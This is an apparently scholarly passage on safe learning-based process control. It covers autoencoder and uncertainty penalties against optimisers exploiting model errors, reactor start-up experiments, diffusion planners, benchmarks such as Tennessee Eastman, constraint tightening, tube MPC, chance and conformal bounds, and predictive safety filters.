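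$$\nabla p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = p_\sigma(\tilde{x})\,\frac{g(\tilde{x})-\tilde{x}}{\sigma_n^2}$$

Dividing both sides by $p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ and rearranging gives

$$g(\tilde{x})-\tilde{x} = \sigma_n^2\,\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$$

The network's correction therefore points towards more common windows. If the noise is small, $p_\sigma$ is close to $p$, and the planner can use the correction in place of the unknown gradient, with $\sigma_n^2$ absorbed into $\alpha$. For each action $u_i$,

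$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{reg}}}{\partial u_i} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_i} - \alpha \sum_\tau \left(\frac{\partial x_\tau}{\partial u_i}\right)^{\!\top}\bigl(g(x_\tau)-x_\tau\bigr)$$

Apart from a factor of two, the same gradient results from adding the squared size of the correction to the cost and treating $g(x_\tau)$ as a constant. Boney and colleagues found no benefit in treating it as a constant, so they used the plain penalty:

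$$J_{\text{reg}} = J + \alpha \sum_\tau \bigl\| g(x_\tau)-x_\tau \bigr\|^2$$

The electric heater from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose that past heater settings averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 1, that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each window is a single setting. For bell-shaped data the ideal correction is then $-0.2\,(u-4)$. A setting of 5 gets a penalty of 0.04 and a setting of 10 gets 1.44. The fast plan of 10, 10 and 5.6 has a total penalty of about 3, while a constant setting of 4 has none. With $\alpha = 10$ the fast plan still has the lower cost, at 56 against 131. With $\alpha = 50$ its cost rises to 175, and the constant setting becomes the better plan. The choice of weight matters in practice too, and it ranged from 0.001 to 2 across the simulated robot tasks that Boney and colleagues also tried.

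On Ricker's reactor, the penalised plan reached the targets in about ten hours, much sooner than the PI controllers did, and the forecast stayed close to what the simulated plant did. The experiment covered a single production change with one learned model. A reviewer of the paper by Boney and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, wanted a comparison with a planner that used the true equations. Without it, nobody can tell how much further improvement was possible.

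### What the penalty costs

Most of the evidence on the penalty comes from simulated robots. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the plan contained 25 numbers and the model was good after a few attempts, so there was little to exploit and the penalty made no noticeable difference to the plans. For a two-legged running robot called Half-cheetah, the plan contained 180 numbers and gradient search exploited the model easily.

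Boney and colleagues ran PETS, a published planner that uses an ensemble of networks, on the Half-cheetah task. They trained three sets of models for 300 episodes (attempts at the task) each and compared search methods over five episodes per set.

| Search method | Average return without the penalty | Average return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Gradient search (Adam) | Failed completely | 12,796 |

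The standard deviations were around 3,000, so the gain for cross-entropy search is uncertain. The failure of gradient search is clearer. Averaging over an ensemble of networks did not stop this strong optimiser from finding plans that scored well on the models but drove the simulator into unstable states.

Replanning did not solve the problem either. In these experiments each new search started from the previous solution, so the optimiser in effect spent more iterations exploiting the same errors. A plant planner that starts each search from its last plan could also keep exploiting the same model errors, even as fresh measurements correct its estimate of the plant's current state.

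The penalty also discourages exploration. When Boney and colleagues trained models from scratch on data the planner itself collected, the penalised planner learned to run within a couple of episodes. It stopped improving after about ten episodes and never reached the level that PETS achieved with longer training. Adding random noise to the planned actions improved the later results, which suggests that lack of exploration was part of the cause. On a plant, a comparable planner might quickly learn to match the best shifts in its record but then fail to find an operating point that no shift has tried, and using random moves to look for one would be expensive.

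### A reactor start-up with and without the penalty

Plant start-ups are a harder test because the process passes through conditions for which operators have little data. In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) applied a similar penalty to a simulated polymerisation reactor and to a paper machine changing grades. Their method uses offline reinforcement learning, which means it learns from a fixed record without experimenting on the plant.

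Many methods that learn from recorded data exploit their own errors during training. They estimate how good a state is by taking the highest estimated value over all possible actions, including actions that are not in the data. If the estimate for one of those actions is too high, training copies the error into the estimates for earlier states. Conservative Q-learning counters this by lowering its estimates, and implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating actions outside the data.

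HOFLON fits a value function $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ to the returns that actually followed each recorded action. The function estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing as past controllers did. At each step an optimiser chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \;\hat{Q}(s,a) - \lambda_1\,\phi(s,a) - \lambda_2\,\|a - a_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

where $\phi$ measures how badly an autoencoder reproduces the state and action, and the last term discourages abrupt moves. HOFLON therefore optimises one action at a time and has no learned dynamics model, but its optimiser can exploit an error in $\hat{Q}$ just as a planner exploits an error in a forecast. In both simulations it earned more than implicit Q-learning and, on average, more than the best run in its data.

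*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this depended on the penalty. The polymerisation reactor starts with no polymer, and the controller has to bring the concentration to 100 kg/m³ while holding the temperature near 350 K. It adjusts the initiator feed and the coolant temperature every half hour for 100 hours. The training data came from 100 simulated start-ups under PI control. Chan and colleagues trained each type of value function five times and ran each trained version with three sequences of measurement noise, for 15 runs per configuration. They counted a run as failed if its total reward fell below 6,000.

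They also replaced the value function and the autoencoder with one Gaussian process. It gives an estimate $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, and the optimiser maximises $\mu - \kappa\sigma$ minus the penalty for abrupt moves. A larger $\kappa$ makes the choice more cautious. They tried two kernels, the formulas a Gaussian process uses to calculate how similar two situations are.

| Value function | Protection against unfamiliar actions | Failed runs out of 15 | Highest temperature (K) |
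|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | None | 4 | 374.7 |
| Tree ensemble | Autoencoder, original weight | 0 | 363.6 |
| Tree ensemble | Autoencoder, 10,000 times the weight | 0 | 356.8 |
| Gaussian process, Matérn kernel | None ($\kappa = 0$) | 13 | 567.7 |
| Gaussian process, Matérn kernel | $\kappa = 3$ | 0 | 355.7 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel | None ($\kappa = 0$) | 15 | 359.6 |
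| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel | Autoencoder, original weight | 15 | 552.6 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel | $\kappa = 3$ | 0 | 355.8 |

In the 13 failures with the Matérn kernel, the optimiser exploited the model by raising the coolant temperature to its upper bound of 400 K, although it had stayed between 340 and 344 K in every recorded start-up. That far outside the data, the Gaussian process returned the average of its training data. This average was higher than its estimates for alternatives within the data, and the reactor went into thermal runaway.

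The effect of the autoencoder penalty was much less predictable. At its original weight, the penalty varied by at most 0.024 across the possible actions at a typical start-up state, while the estimated return varied by 247. It still prevented the tree ensemble's failures, because tree ensembles give identical estimates for whole ranges of actions and the tiny penalty broke the ties in favour of familiar ones. With the squared-exponential Gaussian process, the same penalty led to worse failures. The runs without it failed because the concentration settled too low, whereas all 15 runs with it ended in thermal runaway. The process had moved to states outside the data where the estimated return was flat, so the choice of action depended only on how well the autoencoder happened to reproduce each one.

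Boney and colleagues argued that an optimiser would not exploit a denoising autoencoder's errors, because such a network learns the gradient of the log density directly. HOFLON uses a different kind of autoencoder, so its failures do not refute this argument. But Boney and colleagues' plain penalty depends only on the size of the correction. A window far from the data would therefore get almost no penalty if the network happened to reproduce it well, and minimising the penalty could lead an optimiser to such a window.

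Setting $\kappa = 3$ prevented failures with both kernels, although Chan and colleagues chose this value using the same noise sequences as in the reported runs. At $\kappa = 0.25$ the squared-exponential version still failed in 12 of 15 runs, while at $\kappa = 0.5$ the Matérn version failed in none. The two versions predicted held-out start-ups almost equally well, so comparing their accuracy on recorded data would not have revealed the difference in failures.

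### Familiar plans and safe plans

Another reviewer of Boney and colleagues' paper objected to the claim that the method suited tasks where safe exploration matters. The reviewer wrote that the penalty makes the model more reliable along a plan, which is different from keeping the system out of states in which it will break. Repeated use could also become dangerous, because each round of planning adds its results to the record. Moves at the edge of past experience then become familiar, and the next round can go a little further. If every round allowed a reactor to run 2 K hotter than before, five rounds would add 10 K, and the penalty would not prevent further increases.

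The start-up experiments support the distinction. Four of the 100 recorded start-ups scored below the threshold that Chan and colleagues used for failure. An autoencoder trained on the record learns to reproduce those runs along with the good ones, so the penalty does not steer the optimiser away from repeating them. Real plant records also contain upsets, near misses and bad habits. Engineers could remove the bad runs before training, but they would have to recognise them first, and the model would lose its examples of how trouble develops.

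Unfamiliar moves were often harmless. With the Matérn kernel and $\kappa = 0.5$, a median of 42 per cent of the steps in the first 20 hours lay outside the recorded data, measured by distance to the nearest records, yet none of the 15 runs failed. At $\kappa = 3$ the share was 7.5 per cent, and the median reward was about the same. A cautious operator might make an unfamiliar move for good reason, such as cutting the feed further than anyone has before when a cooling pump fails. A strong familiarity penalty would discourage such a move.

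The penalty is still useful despite this objection. The optimiser chose a dangerous coolant temperature of 400 K because the value function was wrong about unfamiliar actions, and penalising uncertainty removed that cause of danger. However, the penalty does not include the reactor's pressure or temperature limits, so a plant still needs limits that apply to both familiar and unfamiliar plans.

### Generating plans and marking the limits of a model

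Diffusion models extend the denoising idea from correcting a plan to generating one. Training takes a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$, with its states and actions, and mixes in increasing amounts of noise $\varepsilon$:

$$\tau^t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls towards zero as $t$ increases, until almost nothing of the original remains. A network learns to predict the noise. To make a plan, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time until it is left with a trajectory. *CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) describes how Diffuser, a planner that much later work builds on, produces all the time steps of a plan together. The gradient of the reward steers each denoising step towards better plans, and the software can set a goal by fixing the final state.

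Such a planner tends to stay near its data because it has learned to produce trajectories like those in the record. It also inherits the record's flaws, and reward guidance can still pull it away from the data. Durkin and colleagues describe newer versions that allow promising unfamiliar actions while penalising harmful ones, which requires a reliable way to tell the two apart.

A generated trajectory may also be physically impossible, because the network generates temperatures and valve positions together, and those valve positions might not produce those temperatures. *Dynamics-aware Diffusion Models for Planning and Control* (2025) addresses this by projecting the trajectory, at each denoising step, closer to one the system can follow. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) reviews a related method that also tightens the constraints to allow for model error.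 These steps take time, and *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control* (2026) lists slow inference as a limitation of diffusion planning.

With a grey-box model, engineers can more explicitly mark where the learned part applies. *Control of an industrial distillation column using a hybrid model* (Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues, 2023) combines a simple physical model with a learned correction. It uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around recorded points, to estimate where the correction is trustworthy. During operation, the method records recently visited operating points and extends the boundary if the model proves accurate there.

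Unlike a penalty, an explicit boundary can serve as a limit that the planner cannot exceed for the sake of a large predicted profit, and a screen can show an operator when a proposal lies outside it. Extending the boundary could also overcome the plateau that Boney and colleagues found. But the criterion for extending it is the model's accuracy, and a model can be accurate in a region where nobody should run the column.

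### Results on standard simulated plants

Standard benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same equations, and some include the comparison with a perfect model that Ricker's reactor experiment lacked. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated process units to compare reinforcement-learning policies with an MPC controller that is given the exact equations, the true state and the future disturbances. No real controller has this information, so the MPC controller's score serves as an upper bound.

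Bloor and colleagues trained three common reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG, PPO and SAC) for 50,000 steps each and compared them with a controller that had a perfect model of the process. On a cooled reactor whose concentration had to follow changing setpoints, DDPG came closest to that controller's performance, and PPO held the wrong concentration at two of the three setpoints. On a five-stage extraction column, SAC came closest and PPO again settled away from its target. SAC did this by adjusting the gas flow, which the perfect-model controller left constant. DDPG moved the same flow aggressively in some runs, and its results varied more. The study used the same random seed to train every algorithm, so the rankings may partly reflect chance.

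A simulator can also help to write procedures for operators. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2019) describes a system that does this for a vinyl acetate plant. A planner uses written rules about the plant, such as that a rise in ethylene feed pressure increases the reading of a particular flowmeter, to decide which controls to adjust and explain why. A reinforcement-learning agent uses trial and error on a physical simulation to find how much to adjust them. The operator reads the explanation and decides whether to adopt the procedure.

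In the experiment, the ethylene feed pressure suddenly rose to 120 per cent of normal. Every minute for half an hour, the agent read seven sensor values and changed the setpoint of the vaporiser's pressure controller. It received a reward for keeping the vaporiser pressure near its normal value. The pressure recovered within a few minutes, whereas under ordinary PID control it had not settled after 30 minutes. In a harder version, the size and speed of the disturbance and the time at which the agent began to respond varied at random. The agent's reward tended to rise during training.

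These results were preliminary. The researchers carried out the planner's reasoning by hand, which reduced the problem to a single setpoint before the agent began. The reward depended only on the vaporiser pressure, so it could not show whether the procedure disturbed the reactor downstream. The agent was also trained and tested on the same simulator, so the experiment could not detect whether it exploited the simulator's errors.

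The Tennessee Eastman process is a larger benchmark based on a real chemical plant. It has a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper, and becomes unstable without control. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses it to test language models as supervisors. A model received a summary of the plant's condition and could change setpoints within fixed ranges, activate ready-made protective controls, do nothing or order a shutdown. Software checked most of its proposals against a six-hour simulation before applying them. The test covered 13 scenarios with three noise sequences each, for a total of 39 episodes.

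With basic control alone, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 scenarios. With the protective controls switched on from the start, it never tripped. Under four configurations of three language models, it tripped zero, one, two and zero times. A simple table of rules did as well as the language models on the 15 scenarios that tripped the basic controls, so avoiding a trip in those scenarios did not require a language model. The models were far better than the rules at diagnosis. The best configuration identified the cause in all 15 scenarios, and the rule table identified it in 2.

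The simulated check contributed little in these tests. In the best configuration it never blocked an action, and the plant also stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes of a repeat without any checks. In one of the failed episodes, a language model intervened against a disturbance that would have corrected itself. Each of its actions passed the checks, but together they drained the stripper until an interlock tripped the plant.

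### What a simulator leaves out

In all these experiments, the plant was itself simulated. Boney and colleagues compared the forecast with the output of Ricker's simulator, which had also generated the training data. Such a test can reveal errors in the learned model, but not errors in the simulator. If the simulator omits fouling, a sticking purge valve or a reaction that begins only at high temperature, a plan that would fail for that reason in a real plant appears to succeed in the test.

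Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, built a test of whether a trained policy is safe to use. It runs the policy under simulated noise, delays, drift and faults, concentrating on conditions close to failure, and then approves the policy, rejects it or abstains in favour of an ordinary controller. On average over Tennessee Eastman and a simulated paper machine, 4.4 per cent of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best of the 14 alternatives, which relied on an ensemble.

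These figures apply when operating conditions match those Jang and colleagues specified for the test. The share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2 per cent with a 10 per cent mismatch and to 19.4 per cent with a 30 per cent mismatch, though regular recalibration reduced the latter to 9.2 per cent. The mismatched conditions were themselves simulated, so the researchers knew how large the mismatch was. An engineer at a real plant has to estimate it, and some of it may come from effects that nobody has thought to measure. Jang and colleagues therefore describe their guarantees as relative to the simulator and also recommend shadow running.

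Even tests in a simulator can cover a narrow range of conditions. Chan and colleagues used one initial state and varied only the measurement noise, so their 15 successful start-ups provide little evidence about how the controller would handle a dirty cooling jacket or an impure feed. Even if conditions had varied, 15 runs without a failure would be weak evidence of a low failure rate, because a controller with a 10% chance of failing at each start-up would complete 15 independent start-ups without a failure about a fifth of the time.

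Simulation used as a safety check has a related weakness. In Alhazmi's work, the simulation that screened each action did not include the true disturbance, and it sometimes predicted that an action would be safe when that action later contributed to a trip. A planner that tests its proposals on its own model has the same weakness, because a model error that makes a plan look good can also make it pass the test.

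None of these experiments included people. Alhazmi made no comparison with human operators, and Kubosawa and colleagues left it to later work with plant operators to evaluate whether their explanations are useful. Simulating a feed-pressure fault, even thousands of times, cannot show whether an operator reading a convincing explanation would notice that the procedure is wrong.

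## Mathematical guarantees: keeping a plan within limits

A mathematical guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions, while a simulation shows only what the planner did in the cases somebody ran. Engineers can keep a plan within limits in several ways, from adding a penalty to the objective to using a separate filter that blocks any action that would leave no way to stay within limits. Stronger guarantees usually require stronger assumptions about the plant or the model's errors.

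### Soft and hard limits

Write a limit as $g(x,u) \le 0$, where $x$ is the plant's state, meaning the quantities that determine how it will respond to the action $u$. For the heater, the state is the outlet temperature and $g = T - 12$. A soft constraint lets the plan exceed the limit by an amount $\varepsilon$ and charges for the excess:

$$\min\; J + \lambda_1 \sum_j \varepsilon_j + \lambda_2 \sum_j \varepsilon_j^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\hat{x}_j,u_j) \le \varepsilon_j, \quad \varepsilon_j \ge 0$$

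*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains why engineers typically combine squared and linear penalties for breaking a limit. The squared term discourages large violations. The linear term can make the penalty exact, meaning the plan breaks a limit only if no plan could stay within it.

Suppose operators lower the heater's limit to 9 degrees but leave the target at 10, and the heater can reach either temperature in one step. With only a squared penalty for exceeding the limit and $\lambda_2 = 9$, the best plan reaches 9.1 degrees, and no finite weight brings it down to 9. With only a linear penalty, $\lambda_1 = 1$ gives 9.5 degrees and any weight of 2 or more gives exactly 9. This result holds for convex problems, in which a plan that is the best among nearby plans is also the best overall. Planning with a neural network is rarely convex, so a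 weight that works in one situation may be too small in another.

Researchers in reinforcement learning often limit the expected total violation instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)\right] \le d$$

where $c$ measures the violation at each step and $d$ is the allowance. A policy could meet this condition by running 99 batches perfectly and losing control of the hundredth.

A hard constraint removes $\varepsilon$ and rejects any plan with $g(\hat{x}_j,u_j) > 0$ at any step. This guarantees that the forecast stays within the limit, but the plant does so only if the forecast is right. The heater plan of 10, 10 and 5.6 kept the forecast within the hard limit of 12, but the altered heater still reached 14.0 degrees.

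### A margin for model error

Constraint tightening subtracts a margin $b_j$, the back-off, from the limit at each step of the plan:

$$g(\hat{x}_j,u_j) + b_j \le 0$$

If the model's error cannot raise $g$ by more than $b_j$, the plant stays within the original limit. The engineer has to supply that bound, and it has to hold for the plan the optimiser chooses, not just for typical plans.

Suppose engineers know only that the gain, the temperature rise per unit of heater setting, lies between 0.5 and 0.7. A first move of 10 brings the outlet to between 5 and 7 degrees. In the hotter case, 5.6 degrees remain at the next step, so to stay within the 12-degree limit the second move must not exceed $(12 - 5.6)/0.7 = 9.14$. If the gain is really 0.5, this safety margin leaves the outlet at 8.57 degrees after two steps, instead of the 9 degrees that a second move of 10 would give.

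The limit restricts the plan more at the third step. The hotter case is now at the limit, so the third move can be at most 3.43, and a heater with a gain of 0.5 stays at 8.57 degrees. Since the temperature is proportional to the gain, no plan fixed in advance can keep the stronger heater below 12 degrees and also bring the weaker one to 10. But this calculation assumes that nobody measures the temperature until the plan is over.

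### Tubes: including the corrections in the plan

Robust MPC counts on future measurements when it sets the margin. The plan contains states $z_k$, actions $v_k$ and a rule for correcting the actions when the plant departs from the plan:

$$u_k = v_k + K(x_k - z_k)$$

For a linear plant $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$, the deviation $e_k = x_k - z_k$ then follows

$$e_{k+1} = (A+BK)\,e_k + w_k$$

If the disturbance $w_k$ always lies in a known set, engineers can calculate the set of possible deviations from the plan at each step. These sets form a tube around the planned states, which must stay far enough inside the limits for the whole tube to fit. Schoellig and colleagues show how to use a learned linear model in this scheme. Engineers treat the model's errors, $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, as part of the disturbance, which becomes $\Delta_A x_k + \Delta_B u_k + w_k$, and find a set containing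 all its possible values.

The heater's unknown gain can exceed the model's 0.5 by up to 0.2, and the setting never exceeds 10, so the extra gain adds between 0 and 2 degrees per step. Choosing $K = -1.6$ makes $A + BK = 0.8 - 0.8 = 0$, so a deviation lasts one step and never exceeds 2 degrees. The planned temperature may therefore go up to 10, and the original plan stays within that limit.

| Plan | Temperatures if the gain is 0.5 | Temperatures if the gain is 0.7 |
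|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no margin | 5, 9, 10 | 7, 12.6, 14.0 |
| Fixed, with margin | 5, 8.57, 8.57 | 7, 12, 12 |
| Corrected at each step | 5, 9, 10 | 7, 10.36, 10.69 |

The guarantee in the last row holds only if the operator or the control system makes the corrections.

Engineers have well-established procedures for building tubes around linear models. Building them around learned nonlinear models is much harder, as *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) explains. One option is to use the model's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between inputs. A one-step error of $w$ can then grow to $w(L^i - 1)/(L - 1)$ over $i$ steps. With $L = 1.2$ and a one-step error of 0.1 °C, the bound after 30 steps is 118 °C, which would rule out almost any plan.

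A better bound is possible if forecasts that start from different states converge under the same actions. Schoellig and colleagues describe conditions under which recurrent networks have this property, called incremental input-to-state stability, and MPC designs that use it to prove stability. These conditions concern the network, so an engineer still needs evidence of how far its predictions can be from the plant's behavior.

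### Limits that hold with a stated probability

Planning for the worst case can leave little room to operate. It also does not suit a model such as a Gaussian process, whose bell-shaped error has no maximum. A chance constraint instead sets a permitted probability of failure $\delta$ for the whole plan:

$$\Pr\bigl(g(x_j,u_j) \le 0 \text{ for all } j\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

The planner usually replaces this with a margin that grows with the uncertainty of the forecast. If the heater's predicted temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the planner must aim for at most 10.36 degrees to stay within the limit of 12 with 95 per cent probability at one step, or at most 9.67 degrees for 99 per cent. Risk also accumulates over the plan, so a 1 per cent risk at each of 30 steps may mean up to a 30 per cent risk of at least one violation.

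*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) proves such a guarantee for Gaussian-process models without assuming that the errors at different steps are independent. The proof does assume that the true dynamics are as regular as the Gaussian process implies. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the effect of getting this kind of assumption wrong. They fitted models to the height of hilly ground, leaving one stretch unmeasured. A model with the right type of wave built in predicted the missing stretch well, while models with wrong assumptions gave biased predictions with uncertainty estimates that were too small.

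Another way to set the margin is by trial in a simulator. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, do this for a controller that, like HOFLON, learns a value function $Q$ instead of dynamics. For each limit, a separate network $G_j$ estimates the worst violation from now until the end of the batch, so that the controller avoids actions that cause trouble only later. At each step it chooses

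$$\max_u\; Q(x,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_j(x,u) + b_j \le 0$$

After training, Pan and colleagues ran the controller 1,000 times with randomly varied process parameters and counted the runs that broke a limit. They then used a root-finding method to adjust the back-offs until the share of such runs matched the permitted rate, and checked the result with another 400 runs.

They tested this on two simulated processes. In one, cyanobacteria make a blue pigment over 240 hours, with limits on the nitrate concentration and on the ratio of pigment to biomass. In the other, a four-hour reactor batch must stay below 420 K and 800 litres. They compared it with a nonlinear MPC that used average parameter values and no margin.

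| Process | Controller | Runs that broke a limit | Product at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment | No back-offs | 82% | 0.169 |
| Pigment | With back-offs | 1% | 0.166 |
| Pigment | Nonlinear MPC | 53% | 0.168 |
| Reactor | No back-offs | 44% | 680 |
| Reactor | With back-offs | 9% | 532 |
| Reactor | Nonlinear MPC | 66% | 714 |

The margin reduced pigment output by less than 2 per cent but the reactor's output by 22 per cent. MPC had high violation rates because it planned up to the limit with an average model, and an MPC with its own back-offs would have been a fairer comparison. Pan and colleagues chose a target of 10 per cent for the reactor because it was the harder case. However, a 9 per cent violation rate is too high for a temperature limit that exists for safety, since a plant running 500 batches a year would exceed 420 K about 45 times. The rates apply only to the parameter variations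 in the simulator.

### Error bounds from trial runs

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a bound without assuming that they follow a bell curve. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, use it to plan robot movements. They take $N$ planning tasks, carry out plans on the real system, and record for each task the largest distance $R_i$ between forecast and reality. The margin is

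$$\hat{q} = \text{the } (1-\alpha) \text{ quantile of } \{R_1,\dots,R_N,\infty\}$$

and the planner must keep the forecast at least $\hat{q}$ inside every limit. For a new task from the same source, the plan succeeds on the real system with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The infinity in the list accounts for the small sample. To promise 95 per cent, the method needs at least 19 tasks, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error seen. To promise 99 per cent, it needs 99 tasks.

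The score $R_i$ also covers model exploitation, because it is defined as the worst error over every plan that looks acceptable on the model. The bound therefore holds whichever plan the optimiser picks. If engineers scored only the moves that operators had made, the optimiser could choose a plan with a much larger error. But nobody can carry out every acceptable plan, so Natraj and colleagues approximate the score with a finite selection of plans, which may miss the one with the worst error. In their tests, planning with the margin completed a substantially larger share of tasks than planning on the uncorrected model.

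The guarantee holds on average across tasks. If 5 per cent of a plant's tasks are start-ups, a planner that failed at every start-up and succeeded at everything else would still meet a 95 per cent guarantee. Engineers could calibrate start-ups separately, but they would need at least 19 start-ups to calibrate on.

A single margin also treats familiar and unfamiliar conditions alike. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, calculate a different bound for each point along the plan. They plan with a neural network, and a second network estimates how large the first one's error is likely to be. Calibration points near the planned state and action count for more, and the resulting bounds set the size of a tube. For one step, the probability that the bound holds is at least

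$$1-\alpha-\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\, d_{TV}(S^i,S^{\text{test}})$$

where $\tilde{w}_i$ is the weight of calibration point $i$. The distance $d_{TV}$ measures how much the distribution of the errors changes when the new error takes that point's place. The sum is the loss of confidence from working in new conditions, and nobody can calculate it exactly without knowing the errors there.

The failure probabilities add up over the horizon, and replanning adds more. A 95 per cent guarantee over 30 steps allows each step a failure probability of 0.17 per cent. Achieving this requires at least 599 equally weighted calibration points, even if conditions never change. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with four state variables and a simulated quadcopter with twelve. It was safer than planning with a fixed bound or no bound, especially outside the training data.

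*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that the standard method assumes exchangeable errors, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive errors in time series, such as plant records, rarely meet this assumption. A week of readings at one per minute contains 10,080 samples, but they may all come from one feedstock and one state of fouling. The building-energy study avoids part of the problem by running the model many steps ahead on its own predictions and using the errors at each step to set a separate margin for that step.

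### Recursive feasibility

A plan can respect every limit up to its last step and still lead to a state with no way out. The heater cannot show this, because switching it off always cools it. Consider instead an invented reactor whose excess temperature $x$ grows by itself:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k - u_k, \qquad 0 \le u_k \le 2, \qquad x_k \le 12$$

From 11 degrees, even with full cooling, the temperature rises to 11.2, 11.44 and 11.73 degrees over the next three steps, all below the limit, and then to 12.07, which is above it. A planner that looks three steps ahead therefore finds an acceptable plan at 11 degrees, but one step later it finds none, because the 12.07 now falls within those three steps.

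A planner has recursive feasibility if finding an acceptable plan now guarantees that one will exist at the next step. Designers usually ensure this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal safe set, which is a set of states where a known backup controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. For the reactor, full cooling stops the temperature rising if $0.2x \le 2$, so the set contains every temperature from 0 to 10 degrees.

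The proof uses the current plan to construct an acceptable one for the next step. Suppose the plan $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ ends in the safe set, and the plant carries out $u_0$. The remaining actions $u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ still lead into the set, and the backup controller supplies one more action that keeps the plant there. Together, these actions form an acceptable plan of the same length, and the argument then repeats. In the reactor, no plan from 11 degrees can end at 10 or below, so the planner would have rejected the move that led to 11.

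This argument holds only if the model is exact. If the model has a bounded error, the rest of the old plan starts from a slightly different state than predicted. Robust designs allow for this by using larger margins later in the plan. When an action that was two steps ahead becomes the next action, its margin shrinks, which leaves room for the error that has just occurred.

### The predictive safety filter

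The same idea can protect a plant from any controller. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Hewing, Wabersich and colleagues, 2020) reviews three lines of research. Most of the work uses recorded data to improve the prediction model, some learns the controller's cost and constraints, and some uses MPC to keep a separate learned controller within limits.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, take the last approach. They extend a method for linear plants set out in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018). Their predictive safety filter receives a proposed action $u_p$ and solves

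$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_p - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{j+1}=f(x_j,u_j), \quad g(x_j,u_j)\le 0, \quad x_N \in \mathcal{S}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the terminal safe set. If a backup plan can follow the proposed action, $u_0$ equals $u_p$ and the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter makes the smallest change that leaves a backup plan. If it finds no plan of full length, it searches for a shorter one, and with an exact model the rest of the last backup plan always qualifies. Once the plant reaches the safe set, the backup controller can take over.

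For an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger scale each limit so that the origin is safe and the boundary is at 1. They then reduce the limit at step $i$ to $1-\epsilon_i$, with

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the size of the margin, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback can bring the system back to a plan. The filter also places a hard limit, rather than a penalty, on the model's uncertainty along the backup plan.

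Wabersich and Zeilinger's main theorem states that, for any margin, the filter will keep the plant safe for all future time, with a stated probability, if the model error is small enough. A backup plan must exist at the start, and feedback must be able to return the system to nearby planned states. The theorem does not specify how small the error must be, so they suggest finding out by simulating the filter on models drawn from the estimated range of parameters. In practice, the guarantee then depends on how good that estimate is.

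The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without passing 185 degrees. With $\rho = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the filter excluded 38 per cent of the scaled range by the end of its 20-step plan. The learning controller succeeded after eight attempts without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. The controller broke the limits when it ran without the filter. However, a distillation column can have hundreds of state variables, compared with two for a pendulum.

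Schoellig and colleagues compare this filter with two that calculate the safe region in advance. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds nearly the whole region by working backwards from the forbidden states on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables already need a trillion cells. A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside a safe region and must not fall too quickly:

$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ge -\gamma\bigl(h(x_k)\bigr)$$

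where $\gamma$ increases from zero and never exceeds its argument. Checking this takes little time, but finding a valid $h$ for a nonlinear process is difficult. The predictive filter avoids both problems by searching for a backup plan at every step, which costs more computation during operation.

Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that a filter can also check a person's actions, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. In advisory mode, the filter could check both the planner's proposal and any revised values the operator enters.

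### When no plan satisfies every limit

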